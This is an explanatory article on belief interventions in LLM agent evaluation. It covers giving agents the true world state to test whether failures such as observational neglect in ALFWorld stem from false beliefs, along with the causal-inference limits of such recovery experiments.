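# Belief interventions in agent evaluation: giving an agent the true state of the world to test why it failed

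## What a belief intervention is

A belief intervention is an experiment that tests whether an AI agent failed at a task because it was wrong about its environment. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading what its environment returns. The environment can be a computer, a website or a simulated house. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that a form went through when the page rejected it, or look for a file that another program has deleted. The experimenter adds a correct description of the environment to the text the agent works from, without changing the environment itself, then lets the agent continue and measures whether it now succeeds.

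The record of a failed run seldom shows by itself why the agent failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) sorts 3,037 failed runs by nine web-browsing agents into types. It classes a run as a belief failure if the agent declares the work finished although at least one required change is missing. For the agents that read pages as text, between 62% and 83% of failures are of this type, depending on the model. The classification is based on how the run ended, so it doesn't identify the cause. It takes an experiment to find out whether the agent misread the page, forgot a step, or would have failed even with a perfect view of the page.

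### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, engineers add a program that passes text back and forth between the model and the environment. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program puts the user's instruction into a prompt, along with descriptions of the tools the model may use, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests an action, the program carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

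The prompt grows with every step, and each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one. The model's weights stay fixed during the run, so anything the agent knows at step 30 about step 3 has to come from this text. Its length is limited by the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the program replaces it with a shorter version, which can leave out observations.

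Whoever controls the program that runs an agent also controls what the agent reads. For example, Bolin explains that if the working directory changes during a conversation, Codex appends a message to reflect the change. An evaluator can carry out a belief intervention the same way, by adding a message containing the true state of the world.

### The key in the drawer

Suppose an agent in a text game set in a house is told to fetch the key and unlock the front door. Its first observation describes a kitchen with a shelf, a closed drawer, and a table with the key on it. The agent tries the front door, which opens off the kitchen. The environment returns a message that the door is locked and that Anna has just moved the key from the table to the drawer and shut the drawer. The agent then searches the table.

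The partially observable Markov decision process, a model from operations research, provides a standard vocabulary for such situations. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains it for AI researchers. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations but never the state itself.

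| Symbol | Meaning | In the example, as the agent turns to the table |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | World state: what is true in the environment at a given step, whether or not the agent has seen it | Key in the drawer, drawer shut, door locked |
| $o$ | Observation: what the environment returns | The two sentences about the door and Anna |
| $a$ | Action | Search the table |
| $h$ | History: the instruction and all actions and observations so far | The text in the prompt |
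| $b$ | Belief: what the agent takes the world state to be | Key on the table, to judge by the search |

A subscript $t$ marks the step. In the formal theory a belief is a probability for every possible state, given the history:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the old belief $b$ gives way to a new one, $b'$, by the rule

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_s T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

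Here $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$, and $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ once the world is in $s'$. The sum is the probability of $s'$ after the action, before the agent takes the observation into account. Multiplying by $O(s', a, o)$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a variant of the story, the agent doesn't know where the key is and assigns a probability of 1/3 each to the table, the shelf and the drawer. If it searches the table and finds nothing, the table's probability drops to zero and the other two rise to 1/2. In the original story, the sentence about Anna moves all the probability to the drawer in one step.

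Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy $\pi$, which chooses the action. The policy receives only the belief, not the world state, so even a flawless policy will search the table if the belief is false. That search will look like a mistake to anyone who knows what is in the drawer.

An agent's belief can also differ from the world state without any mistake by the agent. If Anna had moved the key while the agent was in the garden, even a perfect state estimator would still have placed it on the table, because the best estimate that the history supports (the information state) would have been wrong. In the example as told, the history supports the correct location, so the error is the agent's.

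### Agents without a separate belief

Most agents built on language models have no state estimator. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge et al., 2026) describes the standard design as one in which the model conditions directly on the full history, supplied as a growing prompt. The policy is then $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, with no explicit belief $b_t$. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong et al., 2026) says that the model must instead infer $b_t$ implicitly while it reasons about the next action. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2026) says this is probably a poor design, since the model must keep track of what is uncertain and decide what to do at the same time.

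Anyone diagnosing a failure has to infer what the agent believes, because there is no place to look it up. The evidence that an agent believes the key is on the table may be its choices, its written reasoning, its answers when asked where the key is, or its activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. These kinds of evidence can conflict.

A belief intervention requires something in the agent that represents the location of the key, can be right or wrong, and affects where the agent looks. It does not require the agent to be conscious. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) defines beliefs as the facts or knowledge an agent considers true, which may or may not be accurate. Some would object to the word "belief" altogether, and Shanahan (2024) urges caution with it in *Still "Talking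 About Large Language Models"*, pointing out that a simple chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water. He adds that the need for caution lessens as builders give such systems more capabilities, and an agent that can search a table and read the result already has some of them.

### Why the agent might search the table

The search of the table fits a false belief, but it fits other things too. Here are four candidates.

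- The agent missed the observation. The sentence about Anna is in the prompt, and the model's choice of action shows no trace of it.
- The agent misremembers. It registered the move when it happened, but some steps later it treats the key as still on the table, perhaps because a shortened version of the history left Anna out.
- The agent plans badly. It has the location right and searches the table anyway.
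- The agent cannot open drawers. It does not know the command the game requires, and falls back on an action that it knows will work.

Some recorded failures look like bad planning of this sort. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model in a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal. The whole grid was visible at every step. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported, when asked, that a direction was blocked, but still chose to move that way. The answer and the move came from separate passes through the model, so the answer is not certain proof of what guided the move. Okcu and colleagues also note that wrong preferences can cause failures that look the same from outside, since an agent may know where everything is but pursue the wrong outcome.

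The intervention adds a line to the prompt: "The key is in the drawer." An agent that had missed or misremembered the observation should now go to the drawer, take the key and unlock the door. An agent that cannot open drawers will still fail, though it may get as far as the drawer. The added line therefore helps distinguish a false belief from a missing skill, but not a missed observation from a misremembered one.

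Bad planning is harder to identify. An agent that knew the key's location all along learns nothing new from the line and might search the table again, but a reminder of the drawer just before the decision could also be enough to fix its plan. A failure after the correction is ambiguous too. The agent may have missed what Anna did and also lack the command for drawers, in which case the correction fixes its false belief but it still never gets the key.

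### The three steps and the claim

The experimenter first finds a run, or preferably a collection of runs, in which the agent went wrong at a step where a false belief is a plausible reason. The experimenter then adds a correct description of the world state to the history $h_t$ and lets the agent choose again from that step. This description is called the oracle state because the experimenter supplies it and the agent does not have to work it out. The inserted text is called the true-state note. In symbols, the agent now acts on $(h_t, s_t^*)$ instead of $h_t$, where $s_t^*$ is the oracle state. Finally, the experimenter compares how often the agent succeeds with and without the note. Wang and colleagues ran this form of the test on agents in a simulated household.

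The comparison matters because a language model's output is usually partly random, so a second attempt may succeed by luck. Suppose 100 failed runs produce 20 successes when restarted without the note and 70 when restarted with it. The recovery, meaning the rise in success rate over a suitable control, is then 50 percentage points.

A large recovery is meant to support the claim that the agent failed because its belief was false, and that it was otherwise able to do the task. This claim is a counterfactual about what the agent would have done if it had believed the truth, with the house, the instruction and its abilities unchanged. So the note must not change the world. If the experimenter put the key back on the table, the agent would succeed too, but the experimenter would learn nothing about its belief. The cause of the failure matters in practice because an agent that loses track of the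 world needs a different fix from one that cannot plan.

The experimenter can also tell the agent, falsely, that the key is on the shelf, and see whether it goes there.

### Beliefs that agents write for themselves

Researchers first put agents' beliefs into words to improve the agents, and only later to test why they failed. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) had teams of three agents play a text game in which they searched five rooms for five bombs and defused them with coloured wire cutters. Each agent saw only the contents of the room it was in. The agents often tried things the rules forbade, such as walking to a room with no connecting hallway or using a cutter they did not have. Li and colleagues then told the agents to keep a written description of the task, including room contents and bomb sequences, and to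 update it after each observation.

With GPT-4 as the model, the share of valid actions rose from 71.8% to 86.1%, so the share of invalid actions fell by about half. The team finished in 12.3 rounds on average, down from 28.3. Both versions of the team earned the maximum score, so the gain was in efficiency. These results come from three trials per condition.

The agents wrote these descriptions themselves, from what they had seen and heard, and nobody corrected the entries, so this was not a belief intervention. An agent that missed Anna's move would write "key: on the table" and search the table. The descriptions also served as memory, because the agents otherwise kept only the last two rounds of history. The improvement may therefore come from restoring facts that were no longer in that history, and it does not show that false beliefs caused the earlier errors.

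Later work shows the risk of having a model write its own beliefs. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) replaced the full history with a belief text that the model rewrote at each step. Success rates often fell, by as much as 58% for DeepSeek R1. Many of the losses were traced to belief texts that left things out, drew wrong conclusions from new observations or recorded events that had never happened. These errors then carried over into later steps.

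Checking the text against the evidence improves performance. In *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a second component compares each update with the evidence before the agent may rely on it, and the system also steps in when the agent stops making progress. The comparison is with the same models working from the raw history. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, success rose from 62.69% to 88.81% for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 81.34% to 94.03% for Kimi-K3 and from 93.28% to 97.01% for GLM-5.3. Without the check on updates, the Qwen agent reached only 73.88%. The checker has access only to the evidence the agent has gathered, not to the true state.

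In Kumar and colleagues' version of ALFWorld, hand-written rules, rather than the language model, maintain the probabilities. The agent can ask where an object is and get back a ranked list of places, which improved the agents' performance. The list does not depend on the model's own reading of its history, but it is still an estimate from observations. If Anna hides the key in the drawer while the agent is in the garden, and the agent returns to find the table bare, the rules will rate the shelf and the drawer as equally likely, whereas a true-state note would give the drawer as the key's location.

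## The experiment on household agents that ignore what they see

An agent can receive the observation it needs and still act as if it had not. Wang and colleagues designed their belief intervention to study this mistake. They measured what their agents believed, gave them the true state of the world, and checked whether both the beliefs and the task outcome changed.

The agents played the household games in *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The games are based on 120 simulated rooms and six types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it in a given place. The agent types commands like "open drawer 1", and the game replies with stock sentences that list what is there. If a command fails or changes nothing, the reply is "Nothing happens". The agent sees only what is at its current location, so a task usually starts with a search. The game also keeps a formal description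 of the whole room, from which an experimenter can read the oracle state.

### The neglected knife

In Wang and colleagues' illustration, an agent looks at a table with a knife on it, then writes that it still needs to find a knife and searches elsewhere. They call this observational neglect, meaning that the agent's reasoning about its next action leaves out what it has just observed. They can spot it because the agents use the ReAct format, in which they write a short thought before every action. An agent that read about Anna moving the key and then thought "the key is on the table" would be another case.

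Wang and colleagues counted the runs that contained neglect for three kinds of agent. The first kind worked from written instructions alone. The second had learned by imitation, here supervised fine-tuning on an expert's recorded runs. The third had learned by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

| Agent | Successful runs with neglect | Failed runs with neglect |
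|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 10% | 20% |
| Imitation | 7% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues describe neglect as a predominant failure mode. That fits the trained agents, but four out of five failed runs by the agent with instructions alone contained no neglect. It is also hard to tell from the gap in neglect between failed and successful runs whether neglect causes failure. A successful run stops as soon as the task is done, while a failing one can go on until it runs out of steps, so it has more chances to include a neglected observation.

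### A belief value from two scores

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases of neglect from the two kinds of trained agent. For each case, they turned the neglected fact into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They added the question to the end of the agent's history and measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" or "no" as the first word of its answer.

The measure uses logits, the scores a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before converting them into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect those probabilities. If the logit for "yes" is one unit higher than the logit for "no", the model is about 2.7 times as likely to produce "yes" as "no".

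The calculation starts with the difference between the two logits, given the history $h$ and the question $q$:

$$s(h, q) = \ell_{\text{yes}}(h, q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h, q)$$

A model may lean towards "yes" on a particular question whatever has happened in the game. To remove this bias, Wang and colleagues ask the same question with an empty history, $h_\emptyset$, and subtract the result:

$$\beta(h, q) = s(h, q) - s(h_\emptyset, q)$$

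A positive $\beta$ means that the history has pushed the model towards "yes". Finally they multiply by $y$, which is $+1$ if the true answer is "yes" and $-1$ if it is "no":

$$A = y \cdot \beta(h, q)$$

They call $A$ the true belief value. It is positive if the history has moved the model towards the truth and negative if it has moved the model away. Its size is a rough measure of confidence.

This example calculation uses invented numbers for the question "Is the key in the drawer?" The key is in the drawer, so $y = +1$.

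| What the model reads before the question | Logit for "yes" | Logit for "no" | Difference | $\beta$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | | |
| The history, including the sentence about Anna | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| The same history and a true-state note | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the question were "Is the key on the table?", the true answer would be "no" and $y$ would be $-1$. A $\beta$ of 0.2 would then give $A = -0.2$, because the history would have pushed the model towards a false "yes".

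In the second row of the table, $A$ is negative even though the logit for "yes" is still higher and the model would answer the question correctly. $A$ measures a shift from the model's default answer, so a negative value doesn't always mean that the agent would answer wrongly if asked. Wang and colleagues compared answers to such questions with the agents' next written thoughts and found agreement of 92% or more.

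### Before the action, after it, and after the observation

Wang and colleagues asked each question at three points: before the agent's previous action, after that action but before the neglected observation, and after the observation. In both kinds of trained agent, the belief value was close to zero before the action, so the agents had no strong view. It became clearly negative after the action. The observation then raised it slightly, but not enough to make it positive.

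An agent might start with no particular view on whether there is a knife on the table. After walking to the table, but before seeing what is on it, the agent leans towards "no", and it still leans towards "no" after reading that a knife is there. Wang and colleagues use the term "belief inertia" for an agent keeping its expectation about an action's result despite an observation that contradicts it.

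The selection of cases explains part of the pattern. Every case was chosen because the agent's reasoning had ignored the observation, so the selection nearly guarantees a negative value after the observation. If the observation had any effect in the right direction, the value just before it must have been even lower. The selection did not determine the value before the action. That value was near zero, which suggests that the false belief arose with the action and was not left over from much earlier in the run.

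Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, found similar behaviour without selecting cases of neglect. They took points in ALFWorld games where an action had just succeeded, changed the reply to "Nothing happens", and measured how far this moved the agent towards the action that would now be right. A score of 0 means the agent ignored the change, and 1 means it fully followed the change. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.03. Only one of the six models tested scored above 0.1, at 0.30. In a separate test, Chen and Chen made some of the agents' actions fail silently. The 7-billion-parameter agent repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, and otherwise continued as though it had worked.

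Belief inertia would produce this behavior, but an agent could behave the same way without any belief about the result. Chen and Chen wrote a simple script that visits places in a fixed order, checks each for the target object, and then carries out a set sequence of actions. It solved all 134 of ALFWorld's "unseen" games, which take place in rooms not used for training. An agent trained on such games may have learned to follow "take" with "clean" and "clean" with "put", whatever the game replies. Chen and Chen also note that replies of this kind never occur in training, so the agents may never have learned to react to them. In very small models, another possible cause is text copying, which Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found to explain most of their tendency to repeat a failed command.

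### Cutting the history to two turns

Language models can overlook information in a long prompt, and an ALFWorld history fills up with lists of objects. To test whether this explained the neglect, Wang and colleagues cut the history in their cases to the two most recent turns, which left the critical observation with little text around it. The agent still ignored the observation and acted on its earlier belief in 95% of the cases.

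For these cases, the check rules out that the agents missed the observation because of older text in their history. It doesn't show that long histories are harmless in general. Observational neglect by definition concerns the newest observation, so the sample contained no agents that had registered a fact and lost track of it twenty steps later. The check also doesn't distinguish a false belief from a fixed routine, because an agent following a routine would also behave the same with a short history.

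### Adding the true state

The intervention used the same 100 cases. In one condition, the agent chose its next action from the ordinary history, which ended with the neglected observation. In the other, Wang and colleagues added a description of the oracle state after that observation. They measured the belief value and the share of tasks the agents completed in both conditions.

With the description added, the belief value changed from negative to positive for both kinds of agent, and both completed more tasks. Wang and colleagues chart these results without giving the numbers, so the exact size of the recovery is unknown. The chart's success axis is marked from 40% to 80%, which suggests that some runs still failed with the description and that many succeeded without it. An agent without the description can still succeed because it can come back later for a knife it walked past.

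The axis for belief values runs from −0.4 to 0.4, where 0.4 means that the history multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.5. If the plotted values are averages over the cases, the agents went from leaning slightly away from the truth to leaning slightly towards it. That is a weak response to a text that supplies the answer, though an average can hide large changes in some cases and none in others.

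Wang and colleagues conclude that failure to update beliefs is the primary bottleneck in cases of observational neglect, and that the agents can reason well enough to succeed once it is removed. The experiment supports this conclusion because it compared the same cases with and without the description, and the belief and the success rate rose together while the world stayed the same. However, it covered only cases chosen because the agent disregarded an observation, so it cannot show how often false beliefs cause failures in household tasks in general.

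Even for the selected cases, Wang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the description's content on success from the effect of adding any text at all, because they ran no condition with a neutral note. A different team, Wang, An and colleagues (2026), found in *The Cost of Failure* that neutral turns inserted into ALFWorld runs lowered success by 0.9 to 5.9 percentage points. In runs chosen because something had gone wrong, added text might instead help by breaking up a repetitive pattern.

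They also did not run a condition with a false description. Chen and Chen did something similar with their own agents. At the start of a game, they added a hint to the task, naming a place that either did or did not contain the target object. In the table, GRPO and GiGPO are two reinforcement learning methods, and the figures are success rates on the unseen games.

| Agent | No hint | True hint | False hint |
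|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, no task training | 18.7% | 36.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, trained with GRPO | 60.5% | 77.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained with GiGPO | 91.8% | 99.3% | 64.9% |

The false hints lowered success sharply, and in every game the strongest agent went first to the place the hint named. The true and false hints differed only in the place named, so the agents were clearly using the content. This makes it more plausible that the description in Wang and colleagues' experiment also worked because of its content.

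The true hints are a reason for caution, however. The agent received them before it had looked anywhere, so they did not correct a misreading. They still raised the GRPO agent's success rate by 17 percentage points, presumably because it no longer had to search. An accurate note can therefore help an agent that has not misread anything. In the neglect cases, the agent had already observed the relevant fact, so a note that only restated it would not have saved it any searching. But Wang and colleagues don't give the wording of their descriptions. If the descriptions also included the locations of objects the agent had not yet found, that could explain some of the recovery.

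The size of the models also limits the conclusion. The trained agents in the rest of the paper are Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The paper doesn't specify which of them produced the 100 cases, or how many cases came from each kind of training.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* that larger models also ignore important information. They placed complete task solutions in several agents' environments. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and computer apps, the documentation mentioned a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". An agent built on gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion parameters, saw this line in 97.54% of its runs and used the command in 0.53%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity about unexpected findings.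 It is not necessarily belief inertia, since an agent can understand that the command exists and still not use it, perhaps because it thinks the command is off limits.

### Estimate, verify, update

The result led Wang and colleagues to look for a way to make agents correct their own beliefs. Their method, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), has the agent write down three things before each action:

- what it expected its last action to do;
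- whether the observation confirms or contradicts this;
- a revised description of the situation, including where the agent is, what it is holding and what it knows about the objects that matter for the task.

The revised description replaces most of the history at the next step. Wang and colleagues call this "active belief intervention", but it is not a belief intervention in the sense used here, because the agent writes the description itself.

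A model can follow the method from instructions alone or learn it in training. The method raised success in every setting in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, which covers ALFWorld and two other simulated environments. On ALFWorld's unseen games, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained by imitation went from 20.1% to 33.6%, and the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO went from 70.8% to 79.1%. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that received only instructions, went from 47.6% to 49.8%. Across all environments, the average gain was 10.37 percentage points with training and 3.28 with instructions alone. The larger gain with training matches the earlier count, in which neglect was common in the failed runs of trained agents and much rarer in those of the agent that received only instructions. But training with EVU also gives a model practice in writing out its reasoning, so better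 beliefs may not explain all of the larger gain.

Wang and colleagues also applied EVU to the neglect cases and measured the belief value after each step. The value began below zero, rose after the estimate, passed zero after the comparison with the observation, and rose the most after the revised description. Some rise was to be expected at that last step, because the model was answering questions about a situation it had just described in its own words.

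To test whether EVU helps only because it makes the agent write more before it acts, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.2 reflect several times before each action in ALFWorld. It completed 46.3% of tasks this way and 49.8% with EVU, and it used fewer reasoning tokens with EVU (138.0 against 153.3). Extra writing alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, though the difference is small. The 49.8% matches the score on the 134 unseen games, where 3.5 percentage points is about five games.

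Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to prediction, arguing that an agent that has committed to an expectation can notice when the observation differs. In their formula and instructions, however, the agent already has the new observation when it writes down what it expected, so the "estimate" is a reconstruction after the fact. Most of the advantage may come from explicitly comparing the estimate with the observation. MEM1, which compresses the history into a running memory without that comparison, reached 64.9% on unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, against 70.8% for EVU.

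*ACCORD* (2026) adds to the evidence from *Beyond Memory* that written descriptions of the world state help larger models too. A separate component combines information from earlier actions and observations into a description of the current situation, which the main agent then uses. On 109 ALFWorld tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 70.6% to 78.0% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 80.7% to 88.1%. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own output, lowered GPT-5-mini's success rate to 62.4%.

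## What recovery does and does not prove about the cause

Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded more often when the prompt included the true state. How much such a recovery shows about why the agents originally failed depends on how the added text helped them.

### The gap between an outcome and its diagnosis

*OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a stock-trading system that people built with the help of language-model agents. Its account did badly for part of 2026 and then rebounded strongly. The team changed code and settings during the bad period and kept no complete record of which version had produced each recommendation, so Liu and Chen could not even establish that a single, unchanged model had been at work throughout. The rebound therefore does not confirm the natural explanation that the model met an unfavourable market, which later improved.

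They use the term "outcome-diagnosis gap" for the difference between what an outcome establishes and the strongest causal explanation that the evidence justifies. They arrange evidence in four levels:

- an observed outcome, such as a loss;
- a symptom, such as a worse result than a stated comparison;
- evidence that links the symptom to one part of the system;
- evidence for a root cause, ideally from an intervention.

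An agent's failed run is an observed outcome, and failing more often than other agents on the same task is a symptom. If the agent writes "the key is on the table" just before searching the table, that associates the failure with its belief but doesn't show that the belief caused it.

Better records of a failure would not show what would have happened otherwise. Liu and Chen point out that a team could know exactly which version of its program produced a losing recommendation and still not know whether another version would have avoided the loss. Likewise, an experimenter could be certain that the agent believed the key was on the table and still not know whether it would have unlocked the door if it had believed the truth. A belief intervention is an attempt to find out by giving the agent the key's true location.

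### The routes from note to success

A causal diagram uses arrows to show which things affect which others. The intended route of a belief intervention is

$$\text{note} \rightarrow \text{belief} \rightarrow \text{action} \rightarrow \text{success}$$

A second arrow runs directly from the note to the action and represents effects that don't depend on changing the agent's belief. The note might interrupt an agent that keeps repeating the same search, or make it more careful because someone seems to be supervising. It might also prompt an agent that already knew the key's location to act on it. In all these cases, the agent succeeds more often even though the note hasn't corrected a false belief about the key.

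The diagram also needs an item for hidden causes, with arrows to both belief and success. For example, a long and confusing run could make an agent lose track of the key and also mistype the command for the drawer. Agents with the correct belief would then succeed more often even if the belief made no difference, because their runs would tend to be easier. Comparing success rates between runs with correct and incorrect beliefs therefore isn't enough to show that belief affects success.

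The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the problem with a barometer. Its reading predicts storms because air pressure affects both the reading and the weather, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with the operator "do". These two quantities can differ:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{belief correct}) \qquad P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{belief correct}))$$

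Claims about the cause of a failure depend on the success rate agents would have if an outside intervention made their belief correct, rather than on the success rate among agents that happen to have the correct belief.

### Conditions for a clean intervention

In the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed, a belief is a cause of success if a suitable intervention on the belief would change success. The encyclopedia gives four conditions that Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set for such an intervention. Applied to the note, they are:

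- **The intervention alone determines the belief.** The note would have to settle where the agent takes the key to be, whatever the rest of the prompt suggests. In practice an agent may give the note little weight or ignore it.
- **The intervention does not cause success by a route that bypasses the belief.** The encyclopedia's example of a violation is a placebo effect, where patients recover because someone gave them a drug, although the drug itself does nothing.
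- **Nothing that causes the intervention affects success by another route.** An experimenter who gave the true-state note mainly to runs that looked easy to rescue would break this condition. Assigning the notes at random satisfies it.
- **The intervention leaves the other causes of success as they were,** apart from those on the path through the belief. Putting the key back on the table would break this condition. So would a note so long that the program had to shorten the agent's history to make room for it.

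In this framework, a causal effect is a difference between two outcomes in the same background circumstances, $B$:

$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

Here $Y$ is success, $x$ is the correct belief and $x'$ is the false one. The circumstances include the agent's abilities, such as whether it knows the command for opening drawers. The effect of a false belief therefore depends on what else the agent can do.

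### Changing one belief without changing others

Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that interventions on mental states seldom meet such conditions. They are typically "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once, and "soft", meaning they don't completely fix the variable they target. One of Eronen's examples is whether negative thoughts cause anxiety. A therapist who tries to reduce the thoughts may also give the patient hope, and if the anxiety then falls, either change could be the reason. Mental states are also difficult to measure, so it is hard to find out what else the intervention changed.

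The objection applies to agents too. A note about the drawer may change what the agent believes about the key, the reliability of its own reading, and whether someone is helping it. The note is also a soft intervention, since the agent can disregard it.

Not all of these changes are a problem. If the agent learns where the key is and so decides to stop searching the table and open the drawer, that decision is part of how the corrected belief leads to success, and the four conditions allow it. A change caused by the presence of the note, such as the impression of being supervised, is a route to success that bypasses the corrected belief.

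Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that psychology explains behaviour by specifying how that behaviour would have differed if an intervention had changed the person's psychological states. This is compatible with Eronen's objection, which is about how hard it is to carry out such interventions and learn from them. Explaining an agent's behaviour by its beliefs can therefore make sense even when the explanation is difficult to establish.

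If the experimenter measures the other ways the note affects success, they can still make the weaker claim that correcting the agent's belief about where the key is, together with what follows from that belief, raised success by a certain amount beyond those other effects. This claim doesn't require the note to change only one belief. It does require the experimenter to have thought of the important other effects, because any they didn't measure are still included in the result.

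One way to measure how a true-state note helps, apart from correcting a false belief, is to give it to agents whose belief is already correct. Any rise in their success must have another cause. This check is useful because Chen and Chen's true hints helped agents that had misread nothing.

In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Eronen (2018) adds that researchers can realistically hold other causes fixed only for groups, and that findings about groups don't establish what caused an individual's behaviour. This is less of an obstacle with agents, because an experimenter can restart the same run many times from the same saved point, with and without the true-state note, whereas a person can't unread a fact. The experimenter can then measure recovery for that individual run, but still can't tell how one particular random attempt would have turned out.

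### Three claims about a false belief

When an agent recovers, people may draw any of three conclusions:

- The false belief contributed to the failure.
- A correct belief is enough for success, given the agent's abilities and the state of the world.
- The belief was false for a particular reason, such as poor memory.

Recovery is evidence about whether a false belief contributed to the failure and whether a correct belief is enough for success, but one can be true without the other. Suppose that agents restarted after a failure never succeed with the neutral note and succeed 30% of the time with the true-state note. If the true-state note helped only by correcting the belief, then the false belief contributed to some of the failures, but a correct belief is usually not enough. If the success rate is instead 80% with either note, agents with the true-state note do well, but so do the others,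 so there is no sign that a false belief contributed. The original failures may have been bad luck. An experimenter who looked only at the runs with the true-state note would see 80% success and might blame the belief.

Recovery can show that missing information contributed to a failure, but other causes may have contributed too. Suppose Anna moves the key from the table to a drawer while the agent is in the garden. The agent returns, doesn't find the key on the table, and searches the same places repeatedly until it runs out of steps. With the true-state note, it doesn't need to search, so it goes straight to the drawer and succeeds. Its ignorance of the key's location contributed to the failure, but so did its poor searching, since a better searcher would have found the key without the note.

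Recovery doesn't show why the belief was false. An agent could recover after reading the same note whether it had missed the sentence about Anna, forgotten it, been in the garden, or been misinformed by another program. These causes need different remedies. An agent that misses observations needs to read them better, one that forgets needs better memory, and one that was in the garden needs to look around again before acting.

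For the same reason, the recovery in Wang and colleagues' experiment is not evidence that belief inertia caused the false beliefs. Their evidence for belief inertia is mainly the belief values they measured before and after the action.

### The four possible results

A belief check measures whether the note changed the belief it was meant to change. Combining the check's result with the success rate gives four possible results. The table applies when the note is compared with a neutral note and there are enough runs to rule out luck.

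| | Success recovers | Success does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief corrected** | Evidence that the false belief contributed, and that a correct one is enough in the runs that now succeed, provided that side routes don't explain the rise | A correct belief was not enough from this point on. The false belief may still have been one of several obstacles, or may already have done its damage. |
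| **Belief not corrected** | The note helped by a side route, or the belief check missed a real change. No evidence that the false belief contributed. | The intervention did not take hold, so it did not test the belief. |

Without a belief check, an evaluator can't tell the two rows of the table apart. A recovery could come from a side route alone, and a failure to recover could mean only that the agent ignored the note.

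The check on whether the agent's belief changed has to be valid. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) proposes, as a minimum requirement, that a mental state must causally influence any valid measure of it, as temperature influences a thermometer reading. An agent's answer to "Where is the key?" might fail this requirement if the agent has just read a note saying "The key is in the drawer." It could copy the answer from the note while whatever guides its search stayed the same. The experimenter would then record a corrected belief and no recovery, and might wrongly conclude that the belief didn't matter.

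Most experiments produce mixed results. A note may correct the agent's belief in only some runs, and only some of those runs may succeed. The table then applies to groups of runs, not to the experiment as a whole.

### Why a failure to recover does not clear the belief

An agent may have two problems at once, such as a false belief about the key and no command for opening drawers. The experimenter can correct the belief, supply the command, or do both. These success rates are invented:

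| | Command not supplied | Command supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral note | 5% | 5% |
| True-state note | 5% | 80% |

The false belief and not knowing the command are each enough to make the agent fail, so the agent still fails if only one is corrected. The top right cell shows that an agent with the false belief fails even when it knows the command. An experimenter who tried only the true-state note would see no recovery and might wrongly conclude that the belief was harmless.

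The agent may also ignore the note, especially in runs chosen because it had already ignored an observation. Engländer and colleagues' agents rarely used even a complete solution to their task when they saw one. A belief check can reveal some of these cases, but not those where the agent registers the fact and doesn't act on it.

The correction may also come too late. Suppose an agent deletes a folder because it believes the folder contains only spare copies. Telling the agent afterwards that the folder held the originals will not bring them back. The false belief caused the failure, but only a note inserted before the deletion could show this.

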